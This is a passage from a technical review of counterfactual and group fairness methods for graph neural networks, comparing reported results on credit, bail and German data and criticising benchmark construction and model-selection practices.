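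CAF had a flip rate of 0.071, compared with 0.118 for GraphSAGE. This is a modest improvement, given that the data follow CAF's causal diagram and an ideal predictor could avoid all flips without losing accuracy by using the content alone. GraphSAGE had a parity gap of only 0.019, another case in which a small gap between groups accompanies many individual flips.

Several parts of the method contributed to this result. Without the invariance loss, which pulls matched people's content representations together, the flip rate was 0.104. It rose to 0.135, worse than GraphSAGE's rate, without the initial training that supplies labels for matching. CAF's matches were closer to the true counterfactuals than the substitutes produced by NIFTY or GEAR, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge room for improvement.

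Their flip rate compares each person's actual world with one in which everyone's S is reversed, so, like NIFTY's penalty, it fails to detect when a bank marks applicants down for having contacts of another race. Ma and colleagues' versions of the network, in which everyone has the same S, can detect this bias.

GEAR and NIFTY did not consistently beat the ordinary models on CAF's data, so GEAR's success on its own synthetic network did not carry over to a network with different equations.

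Ling and colleagues report that their autoencoder, which uses a prior with several clusters, recovered hidden confounders and made classifiers fairer on several tasks. Recovering the confounders is more informative, because a classifier can also achieve a low flip rate by ignoring most of the data.

### Changing everyone's attribute

Dai and colleagues built two partly synthetic data sets, D1 and D2, from real credit records.

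1. Train a classifier to predict S from a person's original features, and use its probability to draw a new S.
2. Pass the values of S in each neighbourhood through a graph neural network with random weights, which produces a shift in the person's features.
3. Add this shift and some random noise to the original features to get X.
4. Use another classifier to produce Y from X.

They could use these equations to calculate the true effect of giving everyone the same S. They then trained an ordinary graph neural network and compared its true effect with several estimates.

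| Quantity | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of changing everyone's S | 0.196 | 0.688 |
| Estimate from their method, MPVA | 0.179 | 0.672 |
| Causal estimate that ignores ties | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| Parity gap | 0.058 | 0.083 |

On D2, changing everyone's S from one value to the other would change the share of positive predictions by almost 69 percentage points, but that share differs by only 8 points between the groups. An auditor who compared only group rates would therefore miss nearly all of the effect. This can happen when most of the influence comes from contacts and the two groups have similar contacts. Suppose a person's own S changes the prediction by 0.05 and their contacts' S changes it by up to 0.64, but the share of contacts with S = 1 differs by only 0.05 between the groups. Changing everyone's S then has an effect of 0.69, while the gap between the groups is 0.05 + 0.05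 × 0.64, or about 0.08.

Dai and colleagues next trained fair classifiers. On D2, a model trained to satisfy parity reduced its parity gap to 0.009 but still had a true effect of 0.187. On D1, parity training raised the true effect to 0.422, from 0.196 for the ordinary model. Training with the causal measure that ignores ties left the effect almost unchanged on both data sets. MPVA reduced it to 0.001 on D1 and 0.007 on D2. Its accuracy on D2 was 94.9%, compared with 97.2% for the ordinary model and 88.3% for the parity-trained one.

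This comparison favours MPVA because the data follow Dai and colleagues' network causal model and the score is the quantity that MPVA minimizes, while the parity-trained model was trained for a different target. The results show that parity is a poor substitute for this causal criterion, but they don't show that MPVA would do better on data with another structure. GEAR is a more relevant comparison, since its criterion is stricter than Dai and colleagues' when both use the same causal model. On D2, GEAR's measure of unfairness did not match the true effect at different settings, but its training never sets a whole network to one value of S.

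The test violates an assumption of Dai and colleagues' identification theorem, which requires a person's position in the network to block every non-causal path from S to X. The original features confound S and X because they influence both, and network position does not block the path through them. Unless MPVA received the original features separately, its close estimates suggest that the resulting bias was small in these data.

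MPVA is highly accurate on D2 even though S has such a large effect. The researchers measured accuracy in the actual network but fairness in two imagined ones, in each of which everyone has the same S. If few real neighbourhoods resemble those in the imagined networks, a classifier can behave quite differently there without losing much accuracy.

Two further experiments examined when the estimate fails. In one, S influenced people up to three steps away. MPVA was most accurate with three layers of message passing, and fewer or more layers increased the error. An analyst with real data would not know the right number of layers. The other experiment used the product A × U to introduce a dependence between the background factor U and the summary A of people's neighbourhoods. The error in the estimated effect rose from 0.008 without this product to 0.059 at half strength and 0.114 at full strength.

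Dai and colleagues present the second experiment as a violation of their conditions. But if they only added the product to the equation for X, both conditions would still hold, because the conditions allow X to be any function of A and U. The growing error would then be a weakness of the estimator in a case the theorem covers.

For two real data sets, every method was scored with the fitted MPVA model. On credit data, the ordinary network had an effect of 0.071, GEAR 0.028 and MPVA 0.004. On a data set of 1,000 German bank clients, the effects were 0.608, 0.367 and 0.003. MPVA is bound to look good here, because the same fitted model supplied the penalty used to train its classifier. If that model is wrong, the classifier was trained to meet the wrong fairness target, and the scores can't reveal the error because they rely on the same model.

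### What is a tie in these data?

According to *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (2022), researchers constructed the German, bail and credit networks from ordinary tables. Ties in the bail network connect defendants with similar criminal records and demographics, whether or not they have met. Ties in the credit network likewise connect people with similar spending and payment patterns.

It is therefore unclear what a counterfactual tie would mean. If a defendant's record would have been different with another race, a researcher could find the new ties by reapplying the rule that created the original ones. The hard part, with or without a network, is finding the counterfactual record. A learned model of how race affects friendship, such as GEAR's decoder, has no friendships to learn from in such data.

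Interference is even harder to justify, because an analyst drew these ties after the defendants had acquired their records. One defendant's race therefore cannot have affected another's record through a tie. If neighbours' attributes predict a person's features, that may be because the analyst connected similar people.

A bank could still run a graph neural network on such data, and an applicant could reasonably object if the race of strangers with similar records changed the decision. Changing the neighbours' S can show whether the model behaves this way, but not how the applicant's life would have gone.

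The bail network also has very little homophily, and homophily is the main reason to expect message passing to reveal a person's group. Only 52% of its ties connect people of the same race, compared with the 50% expected by chance. By the earlier formula, (2h − 1)√k, averaging over 34 neighbours would shrink a difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, to about a quarter of its original size.

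Papers may also use different data sets under the same name. Ma and colleagues' credit network has 137,377 ties, while the CAF paper's has 1,436,858. Both papers use age as the sensitive attribute, but Dai and colleagues use sex.

### A benchmark without the ties

Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, asked whether the ties in these networks help at all. They compared three graph neural networks with a simple neural network that uses each person's features but no ties. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy and the parity gap.

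| Data | No ties | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4%, 0.073 | 71.5%, 0.367 | 69.8%, 0.018 | 70.4%, 0.048 |
| Bail | 88.1%, 0.008 | 84.5%, 0.074 | 84.5%, 0.073 | 77.7%, 0.050 |
| Credit | 76.9%, 0.023 | 73.6%, 0.115 | 73.4%, 0.044 | 73.5%, 0.086 |

On the bail and credit data, the model without ties was more accurate and closer to parity than any other model. On the German data, FairGNN and NIFTY had smaller parity gaps. Qian and colleagues conclude that ties based on similar features mostly repeat what the features contain, and may add noise.

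By their counts, 23,364 of the 30,000 people in the credit data have the same label, so a model that always predicts this label is right 77.9% of the time. That is more accurate than any model in the credit row, and also higher than the 75.5% that GEAR achieved in Ma and colleagues' test. Such a model would also have a parity gap and a flip rate of zero, so GEAR's low flip rate on these data is less impressive than it first appears, although GEAR does rank people better than chance. On the German data, always predicting good credit is right 70% of the time, about as often as any of the four models.

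The rule for choosing which version of a model to keep can matter as much as the method. When Qian and colleagues ran NIFTY on the German data, three rules from earlier papers gave parity gaps of 0.026, 0.082 and 0.056. The original NIFTY paper used one rule for its own method and another for FairGNN. On data about basketball players, one rule selected a version of FairGNN that never correctly identified a positive case and had a parity gap of zero. Qian and colleagues propose a single rule for all methods, which keeps only versions with 90–95% of the best accuracy and then picks the fairest.

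They also built seven new data sets on which ties improve accuracy. Three are altered versions of the German, bail and credit networks. In the German network, they removed 4,000 ties between people in the same group with different outcomes, and added 2,500 between people with the same group and outcome. GCN's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.1%. But the new ties depend directly on the outcomes the model has to predict, so they are even less like friendships than the old ones.

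Two other new data sets use real ties from Twitter. In one, the model predicts whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball, with race as the sensitive attribute. Adding data on who follows whom raised accuracy from 66.9% to 95.2% but also increased the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.81. FairGNN and NIFTY reduced the gap only to 0.78 and 0.70. On the remaining two data sets, which are fully synthetic, NIFTY had a larger parity gap than GCN, while FairGNN's was close to zero.

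These data sets are better suited to testing whether a model can use ties without amplifying group differences. They do not yet test counterfactual fairness, because Qian and colleagues measured only parity and equal opportunity. Researchers could add such a test for the synthetic networks by specifying which equations should respond when S changes. But nobody knows which sport the athletes would have played, or whom they would have followed, if they had been of another race.

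### Can the published figures be compared?

The CAF paper also compares several methods on the bail and credit data. Its figures for GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN (another ordinary graph neural network), FairGNN and GEAR match those in Ma and colleagues' paper, including the standard deviations, so they are not an independent replication. On the credit data, CAF's results also come from a different network, with ten times as many ties as the one used for the other methods. CAF's advantage in this comparison is in parity and equal opportunity, since Guo and colleagues measured counterfactual fairness only on synthetic data.

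Wo and colleagues also tested their method, Fair-ICD, only on statistical criteria. On friendship data from the social network Pokec, it reduced GCN's parity gap from 0.038 to 0.007 and slightly increased accuracy. But Qian and colleagues, who used the same part of Pokec with different numbers of features and ties, found a parity gap of 0.078 for an ordinary GCN. The two papers' results for an ordinary GCN differ by more than the improvement from Fair-ICD.

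The discrepancy is even larger for the German data. Dai and colleagues report that an ordinary GCN classified 97.6% of the clients correctly, while Qian and colleagues report 71.5%. Both describe the task as separating good credit risks from bad ones, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Chance or tuning cannot explain a difference of 26 percentage points, so the two teams probably gave their models different information or different labels.
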